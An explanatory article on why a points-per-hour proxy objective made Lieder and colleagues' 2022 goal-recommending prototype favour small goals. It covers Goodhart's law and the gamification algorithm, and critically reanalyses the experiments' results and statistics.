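# Proxy objectives in goal-recommending AI: why a points-per-hour metric selects small goals

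## What a goal recommender does and what a proxy objective is

A goal recommender is a system that suggests which goal a person should adopt or work on next. Some recommenders choose from a list the person has typed in. Others generate suggestions from a job title, an exercise history or a conversation. All of them need a quantity to rank goals by, and the choice of quantity largely determines what kind of goal ranks first.

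*A Cautionary Tale About AI-Generated Goal Suggestions* (Lieder, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes an early prototype of a web application that suggests which of a user's goals to prioritise over the next month. Suppose the application asks a user for the most crucial thing she wants to get done by the end of her life. She enters "write a novel" and guesses that it will take 2,000 hours. The application sets the value of that goal at 100%. She adds four more goals, gives each a value relative to the novel and an estimate in hours, and breaks them into milestones (major steps towards a goal, each with its own time estimate). When she clicks "Which of these goals should I focus on first?", the application names one goal to start with.

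Her list might look like this:

| Goal | Value (novel = 100%) | Estimated hours | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a novel | 100% | 2,000 | 0.050 |
| Learn conversational Spanish | 40% | 600 | 0.067 |
| Renovate the kitchen | 20% | 200 | 0.100 |
| Run a half marathon | 15% | 120 | 0.125 |
| Sort the family photographs | 5% | 10 | 0.500 |

Ranking the goals by value puts the novel first, while ranking them by value per hour puts the photographs first and the novel last. The invented numbers make the two orders exact opposites, which will rarely happen with real lists. The application ranks milestones instead of whole goals, and it replaces the raw values with points, which a to-do list algorithm assigns to milestones to show their long-term worth. It then calculates points per hour in the same way, by dividing a milestone's points by the user's estimate of the hours the milestone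 needs.

A goal's value is how much it is worth in total, and its value per hour is that total divided by the hours of work it takes. Someone deciding what to have done by the age of seventy wants the total, though someone with a free afternoon may well want the rate. Lieder and colleagues wanted to direct people towards important, far-sighted goals but ranked goals by value per hour. In their experiment, users rated the resulting suggestions as less useful than goals picked at random from the users' own lists.

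### Information, ranking and presentation

Any goal recommender has three parts: the information it collects, the quantity it ranks by, and the way it presents the result.

A goal recommender can work from little information about the user. Betterworks' *Goal AI Assist*, a feature of a workplace goal-setting product, works partly from the user's job title and department. By contrast, the health coach in *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025) is instructed not to make a recommendation on a new goal until it has established why the user wants it, what achieving it would mean to them, which constraints apply and what kind of action they prefer.

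A person's reasons are hard to infer from their behaviour alone. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) presents Tempo, a program that infers a person's long-term aims from screenshots of their everyday computer use. Tempo does not rank goals, but a recommender would need much the same description of them. In the paper's running example, someone planning a move makes a spreadsheet of costs and messages a partner about local schools. That person could be building a stable home for a growing family or leaving a community where they no longer belong, and the same screenshots fit both. More data will not always show which explanation is right, so Tempo asks users to describe themselves before it starts and lets them edit what it has inferred.

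The quantity used for ranking varies just as much. In *Physical Exercise Recommendation and Success Prediction Using Interconnected Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mahyari and Pirolli (2020) built a goal recommender for exercise out of two connected neural networks. One predicts a person's next exercise from the previous three. The other estimates the probability that this person will complete it, and the aim is to suggest exercises with a high probability of completion. The calculation includes neither hours nor the worth of the exercise to the person doing it. Mahyari and Pirolli cite psychological theory on which a goal should be difficult enough to motivate and easy enough to achieve. A completion probability measures only whether the goal is easy enough. Any push towards harder exercises has to come from the networks' training data, which consisted of workout histories that followed schedules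 of rising difficulty.

Goal recommenders differ in how they present their suggestions. The prototype from Lieder and colleagues names one goal to put first and another to follow it, then lists the rest under the heading "Your other goals are". Betterworks generates a list of suggestions, each with an explanation of the data behind it, and the user picks which to keep and can mark any of them with a thumbs up or down. Accurate ranking matters much more for a single top suggestion than for a list, where a good goal in fourth place still reaches the user.

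### Proxy objectives and Goodhart's law

Points per hour and completion probability both stand in for something harder to measure. A proxy objective is the measurable quantity that a system maximises in place of what its designers or users want. In Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, Jonathan Stray describes the choice of a metric as "the intersection of what is right with what can be measured". In most AI systems, the metric becomes part of an objective function, code that scores each possible output so that the system can pick the one with the highest score.

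Designers usually use proxies out of necessity rather than carelessness. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* attributes their use to shortages of time and resources. Sometimes the information designers need also doesn't exist yet. Journal editors would like to know whether a study will replicate before they accept it, but they can't. Similarly, nobody knows on Sunday evening whether the novel will be written, or whether its author will be glad of it.

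Some proxies work for some users but not others. According to *Adaptive Interventions with User-Defined Goals for Health Behavior Change* (2023), adaptive health apps typically optimise one shared outcome, such as step count, tacitly assuming that everybody wants more of it. But a man with a bad knee may want a steady 4,000 steps a day and no more. Other proxies fail more generally. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) recount in *What are you optimizing for?* that early recommender systems often showed people the items they were most likely to click on, which rewarded attention-grabbing titles whether or not the content was good.

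This problem is usually called Goodhart's law. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains that the economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975, after central banks had adopted monetary measures as targets and the measures had stopped working. Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* explains that this happens because people respond to the measure. For example, researchers whose livelihood depends on publication counts will make sure their counts are high.

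That explanation does not fit the woman with the novel, who has no reason to game her own to-do list. A proxy can fail without anyone gaming it, because the system picks the top score. A goal's measured score can be written as M = V + E, where V is what the goal is really worth to her on the same scale and E is the gap between the two. A system that picks the highest M will favour goals with a high V, but also goals with a large positive E. If every gap is small, the pick is usually a good one. If a few goals have very large positive gaps, they take the top places, even when the measure is accurate for most goals.

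El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends critically on how often very large gaps occur (the "tail" of their distribution). They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, where it does harm. Earlier formal work assumed that the gap is independent of the true worth. That seems doubtful for goals, since big ones tend to need many hours, and dividing by hours tends to lower their scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption. They found that the dependence does not change the nature of the effect when extreme values of both worth and gap are rare. For cases where extreme gaps are more common, they constructed an example in which over-optimisation occurs.

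These theorems concern ever stronger optimisation, and picking one goal out of five is very weak optimisation. A designer can use them as something to check, but not as a forecast of what a particular assistant will do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a more modest claim that is probably the one to keep in mind: a positive correlation between M and V does not establish that the option with the highest expected M also has the highest expected V. The paper adds that not every proxy becomes harmful, and that the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the setting.

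### Stated and revealed preferences

A proxy is based on either stated or revealed preferences. Stated preferences are what users say they want or value when asked. Revealed preferences are what a system infers they want from clicks, viewing and other behaviour. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) note in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* that platforms favour algorithms built on behaviour because behaviour can quickly be turned into a metric and users don't have to give explicit input.

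Self-reports and behaviour are both imperfect evidence of what people want. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, observe that people may report their preferences inaccurately and that the wording of a question can sway the answer. Behaviour shows only a choice among the options available at the time. It also doesn't show what people think of their own tastes, since someone can enjoy a film and wish she didn't. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that nobody can infer such second-order preferences from behavioural data, so a system designed to respect them can hardly avoid asking.

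*Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) reports that companies have widely abandoned systems that used ratings, because ratings were less effective at predicting behaviour. Past behaviour should predict future behaviour better than ratings do, so this result is little evidence about which source is closer to what people value.

The prototype from Lieder and colleagues relies entirely on what users state. They supply the goals, the values and the hours, so the usual complaint about click-driven feeds does not apply. But asking people is not enough by itself, because a formula still has to turn their answers into recommendations. The woman with the novel never said that she wanted the most value per hour.

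### Why a goal is harder to recommend than a film

A goal recommender suggests goals that the user must work to achieve. If it suggests learning Spanish, the user has to put in 600 hours, and the suggestion is worth nothing unless she does. How good the suggestion is therefore depends partly on whether she is willing to do the work. This is not really true of film recommendations, because other people have already made the film and the viewer only has to spend two hours watching it.

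The value also arrives late. By the next morning the streaming service has a record of whether she finished the film, along with data from millions of other viewers, while the novel may take ten years. Her goals may shift in the meantime. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) describes goals as things that people refine, reprioritise and expand as they act on them. It also cites research in which people often left out objectives that they later recognised as important, so the best goal for the woman on Sunday evening may not be on her list.

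A goal recommender rarely receives information about how its suggestions turned out. The 2022 prototype consists of an interface for entering goals, the algorithms, and the suggestion page, none of which records what happens afterward. The exercise data that Mahyari and Pirolli used are much more informative, since participants reported after each exercise whether they had completed it, but even these reports don't show whether the exercise did the person any good. A streaming service with a bad proxy can at least run a trial and look at cancellations, whereas a goal recommender could give poor advice for years without receiving any signal of it.

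Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, list three points at which delegation to an AI system can fail: working out what one wants, conveying it to the system, and having the system turn it into the right actions. A goal recommender can fail at all three. The user may not know what she wants, a percentage may be a poor way to express it, and the ranking may turn a good answer into the wrong suggestion. These failures could come to matter more, since Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, expect that people may turn to AI assistants when they make long-term plans or choose life goals.

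### What would count as a good suggestion

We need a standard for a good suggestion before we can say that a proxy objective has failed. At least three are possible: how the user rates the suggestion now, what she thinks of it later on reflection, and what results from following it.

Experiments use the present rating because it is quick and easy to collect, but it is a forecast by someone who hasn't started the work. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) warns against treating any rating as a single true degree of preference, because ratings change with the question, the rater's mood and the available reference points. Lieder and colleagues relied on such ratings but acknowledged that users' intuitive judgements might be biased against objectively good goals. They asked for future studies to add objective measures, such as the effect of the suggestions on later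 productivity.

People know more when they judge a recommendation later. Stray and colleagues draw on arguments from AI alignment, political philosophy and bioethics to claim that informed and perhaps retrospective judgements are better than immediate ones, citing people who watch more television than they afterwards endorse. They suggest showing users a summary of the past month's recommendations and asking how well these matched their goals. A month is long enough to judge a film feed but far too short to judge the goal of writing a novel. A person who has put 1,500 hours into a manuscript is also unlikely to judge neutrally whether she should have begun, and she cannot look back on the goals she never pursued.

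Measuring actual results avoids some of these problems but raises another, because somebody has to decide which result to count. Completion is the easiest to record, but it favors small goals. The woman will almost certainly finish sorting the photographs. She may rate the novel her most important goal at the start, abandon it at chapter nine, and still say at seventy that it was the right thing to try. Molinaro and colleagues argue that discovering more important goals may itself be a positive outcome "despite a lower completion rate". A recommender that moved ten people from photographs to novels would probably lower the number of goals they finish, so a system that measured its success by completions would learn to stop recommending novels.

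## How the to-do list algorithm assigns points

The 2022 prototype divides points by hours, using points from a program designed for a different purpose. Stojcheski, Felso and Lieder (2021) present the program in *Optimal to-do list gamification* as a way to help people who already have a list of projects decide what to work on today. They assume that people choose tasks by immediate cost and reward, and so keep putting off important but unpleasant ones. To counter this, they use optimal gamification, which adds points to tasks so that the most rewarding next task is also the best one in the long run.

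The idea came from Lieder and Griffiths's *Helping people make better decisions using optimal gamification*. App designers were already awarding points and badges, but they had no theory of which incentives would work. Lieder and Griffiths borrowed one from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains programs by rewarding them. Researchers in that field use "reward shaping", adding extra rewards along the way so that a program learns faster.

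### From a list to a decision problem

The user enters goals, each with a value, a deadline and a list of tasks, and estimates how long each task will take. In the paper's example, a student wants to take part in a seminar (value 500), learn the mathematics of machine learning (1,000) and finish a master's degree (5,000).

The program treats the list as a semi-Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of choices that take different lengths of time. The state is the set of tasks the user has finished. Each task she chooses moves her to a new state some hours later and brings a reward or a penalty.

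People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, a bias called the planning fallacy. To correct for this, the program multiplies every estimate by 1.39, so the student's three hours of exercises appear on her list as "about 4 hours and 11 minutes". It also allows for a spread of possible durations around the corrected figure. Stojcheski and colleagues didn't know the right multiplier for their own users, so they took 1.39 from a 1967 study of project planning by William King and Talmadge Wilson. Because the multiplier is the same for every task, it can correct a general tendency to underestimate, but it can't help someone whose estimate is badly wrong for the novel and about right for the photographs.

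Each hour of work subtracts a fixed number of points, which represents the user's time and effort. The user earns a goal's value only when she has finished all its tasks. If she misses deadlines, the program multiplies that value by 1/(1 + β), where β grows with how late she is, so β = 1 halves the value. She can also "slack off", which gives a small reward immediately and ends the work for good. This option lets the program discard goals that aren't worth the effort, although the size of the reward is arbitrary.

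The model also assumes that the user finishes every task she starts. This is reasonable for a two-hour reading assignment but very optimistic for a novel that takes 2,000 hours to write.

### The reward for getting closer

In this model, work brings only penalties until the end of a goal. Someone who looks no further than the next task will pick the one with the smallest penalty, or slack off, so the points have to offset that.

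Let V*(s) be the most that a person in state s can still expect to gain, after subtracting the cost of work, if she makes the best choice at every step. The basic reward for doing task a is the change in this quantity:

f*(s, a) = E[V*(s')] − V*(s)

Here s' is the state after the task, and E is an average over the possible durations. Researchers call f* a pseudo-reward because the designer adds it to the rewards the task already has.

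Suppose the woman with the novel makes a separate list for her house. Renovating the kitchen is worth 100 and involves two jobs, collecting quotes (five hours) and stripping out the old units (twenty hours). Relabelling the spice jars is worth 1 and takes three hours. These hours already include the correction, and each hour of work subtracts 1 from the total value. There are no deadlines, and slacking off is worth 0.

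Her best plan is to do both kitchen jobs and ignore the jars, for a gain of 100 − 25 = 75. That is V* at the start. Once she has the quotes, only twenty hours of work remain before she collects the 100, so V* rises to 80 and the quotes have earned her 5. The other figures follow in the same way:

| Job | Hours | Immediate reward (r) | f* | f* + r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect quotes | 5 | −5 | 5 | 0 |
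| Strip out old units | 20 | −20 | 20 | 0 |
| Relabel spice jars | 3 | −3 | 1 | −2 |

The jars rank first on immediate reward alone because they take the least time, but they rank last once she adds f*. The kitchen jobs tie because, without deadlines, their order makes no difference.

This works for any list. By definition, V*(s) is the largest value of E[r + V*(s')] among the available choices. The expected sum of a task's points f* and its immediate reward r is E[r + V*(s')] − V*(s). Since V*(s) is the same for every task, the task with the highest expected sum is an optimal choice. A person who always picks that task therefore follows the optimal plan throughout, without ever thinking beyond the next task.

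Lieder's group published this result in 2019 with an extra discount factor on V*(s') to account for the chance that later rewards never become available. The 2021 formula omits this factor, which is strictly correct only if future rewards count in full.

The guarantee applies to a sum, not to points divided by hours. It also takes the user's values as given, so if she grossly overrates relabelling her spice jars, the plan that is optimal under those values will prioritize it.

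The subtraction in f* also stops people from building up a score by repeatedly doing and undoing tasks. Because the points are a difference between two states, undoing a task loses as many points as doing it earned (ignoring discounting). Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that extra rewards are guaranteed to leave the best plan unchanged only if they take this form.

V* is hard to compute in practice because a list of n tasks has 2^n possible states. In Scientific American's *“Cognitive Prosthesis” Enhances Productivity*, Lieder said that one limitation of the 2019 tool was that it worked only for short lists. Stojcheski and colleagues handled longer lists by solving each goal separately and then choosing an order for the goals. A conventional method needed about 193 seconds for 16 tasks, while theirs handled 800 tasks in about the same time. However, their method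 finishes one goal before starting another, so it can miss a plan that meets more deadlines by alternating between goals.

In *Optimal To-Do List Gamification for Long Term Planning*, Consul, Stojcheski and colleagues (2021) extended the method to nested sub-goals and to tasks that are worth doing for their own sake. They compared it with an exact calculation on 28 handmade lists, and it performed equally well on all of them. In a separate example, the most valuable goal has a value of 5,000 but needs about 505 units of time and has a deadline of 50. All its tasks score below slacking off, so the program drops the goal. That is the right decision for this list, but it shows that a high value doesn't guarantee high points.

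### The numbers on the screen

The sums in the table would make a discouraging to-do list, with the best tasks at zero and everything else below it. The user sees a rescaled version:

points = m × f* + b + E[r]

Stojcheski and colleagues set m to 1.1, and they choose b so that the points for all n tasks add up to the total value of the goals. Setting the sum of the points equal to that total and solving for b gives:

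b = (sum of goal values − m × sum of f* − sum of E[r]) / n

For the house list, this is (101 − 28.6 + 28)/3, or about 33.5. The quotes get 34.0 points, the old units 35.5 and the spice jars 31.6.

m is meant to break ties in favour of longer tasks, which is why the old units now come out ahead of the quotes. The rescaling doesn't quite preserve optimality for someone who always picks the highest score, although Stojcheski and colleagues describe it as optimality-preserving. For example, a twenty-hour job worth 19 would be slightly unprofitable, but before the offset it would score 1.1 × 19 − 20 = 0.9, compared with 0.5 for the quotes. Once she has stripped out the old units, she would do that job before collecting the quotes. Such errors occur only when the choice is close, so they probably matter little in practice.

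The displayed points already include the immediate cost r, so the user's rule is to pick the task with the most points. Consul and colleagues define the optimal policy for their version this way. If the user also ranks a task lower because she dreads it, she counts the cost twice.

The offset b has a much larger effect on the numbers. It adds the same amount to every task's points, so the spice jars get 31.6 points out of 101 even though they aren't worth doing. This is harmless to someone who picks the top task, because the order doesn't change. But only the differences between tasks' points are informative.

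The student's tasks also have similar point values. The four for her first day have 686, 684, 683 and 619 points, although their corrected times range from about 1 hour 24 minutes to more than four hours. The task with 619 points belongs to the master's degree, by far her most valuable goal. It probably scores lowest because that goal has the latest deadline and can wait. The points are useful for planning a day, but they are a poor guide to which goal matters most.

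### Productivity as a rate

Stojcheski and colleagues define productivity as the value a person generates by completing tasks within a fixed amount of time. In their notation, productivity between times t1 and t2 is:

P = [V*(s at t2) − V*(s at t1)] / (t2 − t1)

A single task's productivity is f* divided by its hours, so ranking tasks by points per hour can look like a direct application of the definition of productivity. Lieder and colleagues called the approach "intuitively compelling" and gave no separate derivation for it.

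This reasoning has two gaps. First, the definition suits comparisons between ways of spending the same week, where every plan has the same denominator, but milestones differ in length. Second, the displayed points differ from f* because they include b, and b divided by hours is largest for the shortest task. On the house list, dividing the displayed points by hours would put the spice jars first.

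### The 2019 experiments

The evidence that optimal points help people came from four online experiments that Lieder's group published in 2019. In the first, 186 people played a game in which they flew an aeroplane between six cities, and the best route involved accepting losses before a large profit. Players without help lost a median of 18.75 points per round, while those whose profits and losses included f* gained a median of 5.

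Another group received a bonus of 50 points whenever they moved closer to the most profitable city, with no penalty for moving away. They did not do significantly better than the players without help. The bonus made a bad shortcut look like the best route. The subtraction in f* prevents this kind of mistake.

A follow-up with 316 players tested how to display the rewards. When the game showed f* as stars beside the money, and players had to add the two themselves, the stars brought no significant benefit. When the stars showed the sum, the median result rose from a loss of $0.73 per round to a gain of $0.17. This supports the later decision to include the immediate cost in the displayed points.

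The best-known experiment used a real to-do list. The researchers recruited 120 people, 111 of whom created an account, and gave them ten days to complete five writing assignments for a $20 bonus. One group saw a plain list, one saw the same number of points on every task, and two saw optimal values, shown either as points or as virtual dollars. With optimal values, 85% finished all five assignments, compared with 56% in the other two groups combined. Giving every task equal points made no detectable difference compared with the plain list.

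Optimal values helped mostly at the beginning, raising the share of people who completed the first assignment from 60% to 87%. About 95% of those who completed it went on to finish the rest, with or without the values. Mike Oaksford, a psychologist who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that the difference in completion rates was "quite impressive". The effect is large, but each group had only about 28 people.

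Points may do more to get people started than to improve their work. *Gamification Box* (2026), a study of personalised rewards for dull tasks, found that the rewards increased enjoyment but did not improve cognitive performance in the short term.

The last of the 2019 experiments came closest to testing how people choose between goals. The researchers offered 200 people two projects of five writing assignments each, one worth $20 and the other $1. Among those who saw optimal points, 11% worked on the $1 project, compared with 33% of those who saw no points and 42% of those whose points came from a simple rule that gave longer tasks more points. Optimal points did not significantly raise the share who finished the $20 project, which was 42% with them and 35% without.

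These results are about motivation and priorities within a set list of work. Everyone in the five-assignment study had turned down a slightly larger payment for not taking part, so they had chosen the goal before they saw any points. In 2022, Lieder and colleagues likewise wrote that the earlier experiments concerned goals people had "already selected" and that nobody had tested whether the methods could help people select new ones.

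Even the experiment with two projects left out much of what makes choosing a goal difficult. The researchers set each project's value in dollars, so participants didn't have to judge what a goal was worth to them. The projects also took almost the same amount of work, about 85 and 88 minutes. When two projects take equally long, total value and value per hour rank them in the same order, so the experiment could not have shown which rule is better for choosing goals.

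## The 2022 experiment with a points-per-hour goal assistant

In the 2019 experiments, the researchers set the tasks and assigned their values. In the 2022 experiment, Lieder and colleagues let people enter their own goals, from chores for the next month to lifelong ambitions, and tested whether points could help them choose. They predicted that users would find the suggested goals useful, interesting and far-sighted. Users instead rated the suggestions lower on all three than other users rated goals that the application had picked at random.

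### How the assistant reaches a suggestion

After the user enters her life goal, her other goals and their milestones, the application puts any hours the milestones don't cover into an extra task called "everything else". The woman with the novel might enter an outline (40 hours) and a first draft (1,200 hours), which leaves 760 hours for "everything else".

The application then ranks all the milestones by points per hour and suggests goals in the order of their highest-ranked milestones. One short milestone can therefore put a very long goal first. If she had also listed "choose a working title (1 hour)", the novel would have been more likely to come first, even though the book would take just as long to write.

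### Three groups of users

Lieder and colleagues recruited 259 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and randomly assigned them to three groups of about 86.

The algorithm group and the random group used the same application. Everyone in both groups entered at least five goals with at least two milestones each, along with values and hours, and then rated the goal the application recommended putting first. The application selected that goal by points per hour for the algorithm group and at random from the user's list for the random group.

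The own-choice group never saw the application. These participants listed their goals for the coming week and rated the one they considered most important.

The ratings came from a questionnaire that Lieder's group had developed. *The Goal Characteristics (GC) questionnaire* (Iwama, Wirzberger and Lieder, 2019) describes an early version, tested on 590 people. It measures long-term utility with the statement "This goal won't make a huge impact in the future", where agreement lowers the goal's score, and actionability with "I know how to start working on this goal." *Development and Validation of a Goal Characteristics Questionnaire* (Iwama, Weber and colleagues, 2021) reports that the scales help explain people's commitment to a goal and their well-being, beyond what other measures explain.

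The 2022 experiment used some of these scales to measure usefulness, interest, attainability and how well a goal fits the person's other goals. The fit scale was the test of far-sightedness. Participants also reported how motivated they were to pursue the goal and how many hours they planned to spend on it in the next week. A separate scale measured self-concordance, which is how much a goal expresses a person's own lasting interests and values.

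The table compares the algorithm group with each of the other two. The measure η² is the share of the variation in ratings that group membership accounts for, and researchers conventionally call 0.01 small and 0.06 medium. The measure r is the size of a difference between ranked scores, with 0.1 counting as small, 0.3 as medium and 0.5 as large.

| Measure | Algorithm against random | Algorithm against own choice |
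|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Lower (η² = 0.027) | Lower (η² = 0.067) |
| Interest | Lower (η² = 0.019) | Lower (η² = 0.030) |
| Fit with other goals | Lower (η² = 0.024) | Lower (η² = 0.020) |
| Attainability | No significant difference (η² = 0.003) | Higher (η² = 0.017) |
| Motivation, median out of 10 | 6.3 against 6, not significant (r = 0.04) | 6.3 against 8 (r = 0.45) |
| Self-concordance, median | Not reported | 2 against 4 (r = 0.20) |
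| Planned hours next week, median | Not reported | 2 against 8 (r = 0.50) |

### The harm from the ranking rule

The comparison with the random group is the clearest part of the experiment. Both groups did the same work in the same application and received a suggestion from a computer. Only the method of picking the goal differed, so the ranking rule is the natural explanation for any gap between them.

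The gap in usefulness ratings is about a third of a standard deviation. If we took one person at random from each group, the person with the randomly picked goal would give the higher rating about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

The effect is small, but it is in the wrong direction. The algorithm had the user's own values and time estimates for every goal, and it still did worse than random choice, which used neither. An uninformative metric would have matched random choice, so points per hour must have carried some information about which goals people find useful, but the application favored high scores when it should have favored low ones.

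The life goal may account for part of the gap. Every user of the application had to enter one, so with five goals on the list, random selection would have picked it for about one user in five. The points-per-hour method probably picked it for far fewer, although Lieder and colleagues don't report how often either method did.

The algorithm group also reported less positive and more negative emotion than the random group (η² = 0.006), and less intention to use the application again (η² = 0.016). The difference in intention was smaller among people who do little short-term planning.

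The algorithm group had a lower opinion of its goals than the random group had of its own, but was just as motivated to pursue them. Perhaps a minor goal is easier to agree to, which would offset its lack of importance, but the experiment can't confirm this.

### The cost of a suggested goal

People who chose their own goal had a median motivation of 8 out of 10, against 6.3 with the algorithm's suggestion and 6 with a random one. The ranking rule can't have caused this drop, because motivation was at least as low with random suggestions. Lieder and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of autonomy, citing self-determination theory, which holds that people need to feel that their actions are their own.

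This effect is much larger than the harm from the ranking rule. A randomly chosen person from the own-choice group would report more motivation than one from the algorithm group about three times in four.

However, the comparison mixes the negative effect of being told what to do with the effect of the goal's quality. The own-choice group rated the goal they considered most important, while the random group was given a goal at random. Someone working on her fourth most important goal will probably feel less motivated than someone working on her most important one, even if nobody told either of them what to do. The own-choice group was also thinking about the next week, whereas the application asked for goals for the next month, and unlike the random group, they had not just typed in a list of goals and milestones.

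The experiment had no fourth group in which people entered five goals in the application and then picked one themselves, so the drop from 8 to about 6 probably overstates what people lose when a computer makes the suggestion.

The planned hours are even harder to interpret. The own-choice group planned a median of 8 hours for the coming week and an average of 16.2, so some of them were probably counting something close to a full-time job. The algorithm group planned a median of 2 hours and an average of 3.5. They may have been reluctant, or their goals may have been small enough to need only a couple of hours. The random group's answers to the same question would have helped to separate these explanations, but Lieder and colleagues don't report them.

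### Satisfaction scores did not reveal the harm

Users in the algorithm group rated their satisfaction with the suggestions at 0.61 on a scale from −3 to 3, which is significantly above zero with a medium effect size (d = 0.52). They also gave the application an average overall rating of 0.8 on a scale from −5 to 5, again significantly above zero. A developer with only these figures would have concluded that the assistant worked fairly well.

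The random group's satisfaction was 0.57, statistically indistinguishable from the other group's 0.61. So people were mildly pleased with their suggestions whether or not they were random. The two groups also gave the application similar ratings for usefulness.

The harm appeared only when Lieder and colleagues asked about the goal itself. A user can like having a tidy list of her plans, and credit the application for it, while thinking that the top goal won't matter much in ten years. So satisfaction with a recommender is poor evidence of the quality of its recommendations, at least without a random group for comparison.

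Users in the algorithm group were less inclined to use the application again than those in the random group. Intention to use it again was also low overall, with a published average of 2.7 out of 7, compared with 5.2 for usability. Users of both versions said they would have preferred fewer goals, and they did not think a to-do list app would make them any better at achieving the goals it had recommended.

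### Did short time estimates decide the ranking?

Lieder and colleagues infer that the hours usually dominated the metric, so the assistant "recommended small goals that could be completed quickly". They suggest two user errors that might explain this.

One error concerns value. People are not very sensitive to differences between large quantities, and the application limited values to a scale from 1% to 100%. Users could therefore rate a novel as at most 100 times as valuable as a sorted box of photographs, even if they estimated that it would take 500 times as long. The other error concerns time, since users may have underestimated the hours needed for some goals that only looked small.

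This explanation is plausible, and the most direct way to test it would be to compare the time estimates that the application collected for every goal. If the explanation is right, the goals in the algorithm group should have had much lower estimates than those in the random group. Lieder and colleagues don't report either group's estimates or the values that users had assigned to the selected goals.

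The attainability ratings offer little support for the explanation. Lieder and colleagues write that the selected goals were "more actionable" than both random goals and the users' previous goals, but they found no significant difference in attainability between the algorithm and random groups. The ratings don't refute the explanation either, because the scale measures whether a person can plan a goal and start on it now. A long goal such as running a half marathon can score well on both, since most people know how to start training for one.

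A better check is to apply the ranking rule to the student's four tasks from Stojcheski and colleagues. Dividing their points by her own time estimates gives:

| Task | Points | Estimated hours | Points per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve exercises | 686 | 3 | 229 |
| Write up the solutions | 684 | 1 | 684 |
| Read a paper on probability | 683 | 2 | 342 |
| Read the exam regulations | 619 | 1 | 619 |

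The exercises have the most points but rank last in points per hour. The exam regulations rank second, even with the fewest points. The points differ by only about 11%, while the hours differ by a factor of three, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the hours.

This supports the claim that time dominated the metric but casts doubt on the suggested cause, because the student made no obvious mistake about value or time. The points are close together at least partly because the program adds the same amount to every task. If the assistant's points were equally close together, short milestones would have ranked highest however carefully users had judged their goals. Consul and colleagues, whose algorithm the assistant also drew on, rank tasks by points alone.

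It is also unclear whether the assistant favoured small goals or goals with a short milestone. The two often go together, because a ten-hour goal can't contain a hundred-hour milestone. But a user who breaks her novel into small steps gives it an advantage over a kitchen renovation that she has split into two large jobs. To that extent, the ranking depended on how people happened to write their lists, which would push the results towards those of random choice. This may partly explain why the harm was modest.

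### Could the users have been wrong?

Lieder and colleagues offer another possible explanation, that the suggestions were objectively good but users failed to appreciate them. People might dismiss a small goal as trivial even when finishing it next month would benefit them more than spending a few more hours writing a novel.

One possible explanation is that people prefer goals they have chosen for themselves. Lieder and colleagues reply that this preference can't explain why users rated randomly selected goals above the algorithm's. They are right, because users wrote all the goals on their lists themselves, and a computer chose from those lists in both groups.

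It doesn't rule out a bias against small goals, though. If people systematically underrate quick, unglamorous goals, they would give lower ratings to an algorithm that favours such goals, and we can't tell from the ratings alone whether they were right to do so.

But this defence also undermines the algorithm, because the points depend on values that the same users had typed in a few minutes earlier. If their judgement is too poor to evaluate a suggestion, it is also a poor basis for making one. The defence holds only if the bias affected users' ratings of the suggestions but not the values they entered. This is possible, since the two questions are worded differently, but the data contain no evidence of it.

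Lieder and colleagues wanted the assistant to recommend important goals. Users can judge reasonably well whether a goal is important to them, but they judge less reliably whether pursuing it will make them more productive or happier.

### How much weight the results can bear

All the outcomes are self-reports from a single session. Nobody checked whether participants pursued the goals, or how they felt about them a month later. In an earlier study from the same group, González Cruz, Prentice and Lieder (2021) tested a chatbot that helps people break life goals into smaller actions, and they surveyed users again after a week and a month. They found no main effect on goal-related outcomes, although an exploratory analysis suggested that users made more progress on goals that had looked less actionable. Similar surveys in 2022 might have shown whether a low rating for a suggested goal predicts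 any later outcome.

The sample is also narrow. Of the 253 participants whose gender the paper gives, 210 were women, and all the participants were working for a small fee instead of looking for help with their goals. Lieder and colleagues didn't ask anyone why a suggestion seemed helpful or unhelpful, so we can only guess at the reasons.

The statistics probably make the results look more certain than they are. One comparison between the algorithm and random groups reports 651 error degrees of freedom. With one score per person, that figure should be smaller than the number of people in the two groups, which was about 164. Interest has four subscales, so 164 people would produce 656 scores. The analysis probably treated all of these scores as independent, because estimating four subscale averages and one group difference from 656 independent scores would leave 651 degrees of freedom.

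Four answers from one person are weaker evidence than one answer each from four people. In the worst case, where each person's subscale scores move together perfectly, a rough correction changes the p-values for algorithm against random as follows:

| Measure | Reported p | Worst-case p |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| Fit with other goals | 0.003 | 0.04 |
| Interest | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
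| Intention to use again | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The right values lie somewhere between the two columns. The harm to usefulness is probably real, but the drop in intention to use the application again is doubtful.

Several printed figures are inconsistent:

- For attainability against own choice, the paper gives F = 0.98 with p = 0.0078, but an F of 0.98 would mean a p of about 0.32. The reported effect size fits the small p-value better, so the F is probably the misprint.
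- The application's average usefulness rating is 4.7 out of 7 in the text and 4.3 in the table.
- The effect size for planned hours appears as −0.050, where the test statistic implies −0.50.
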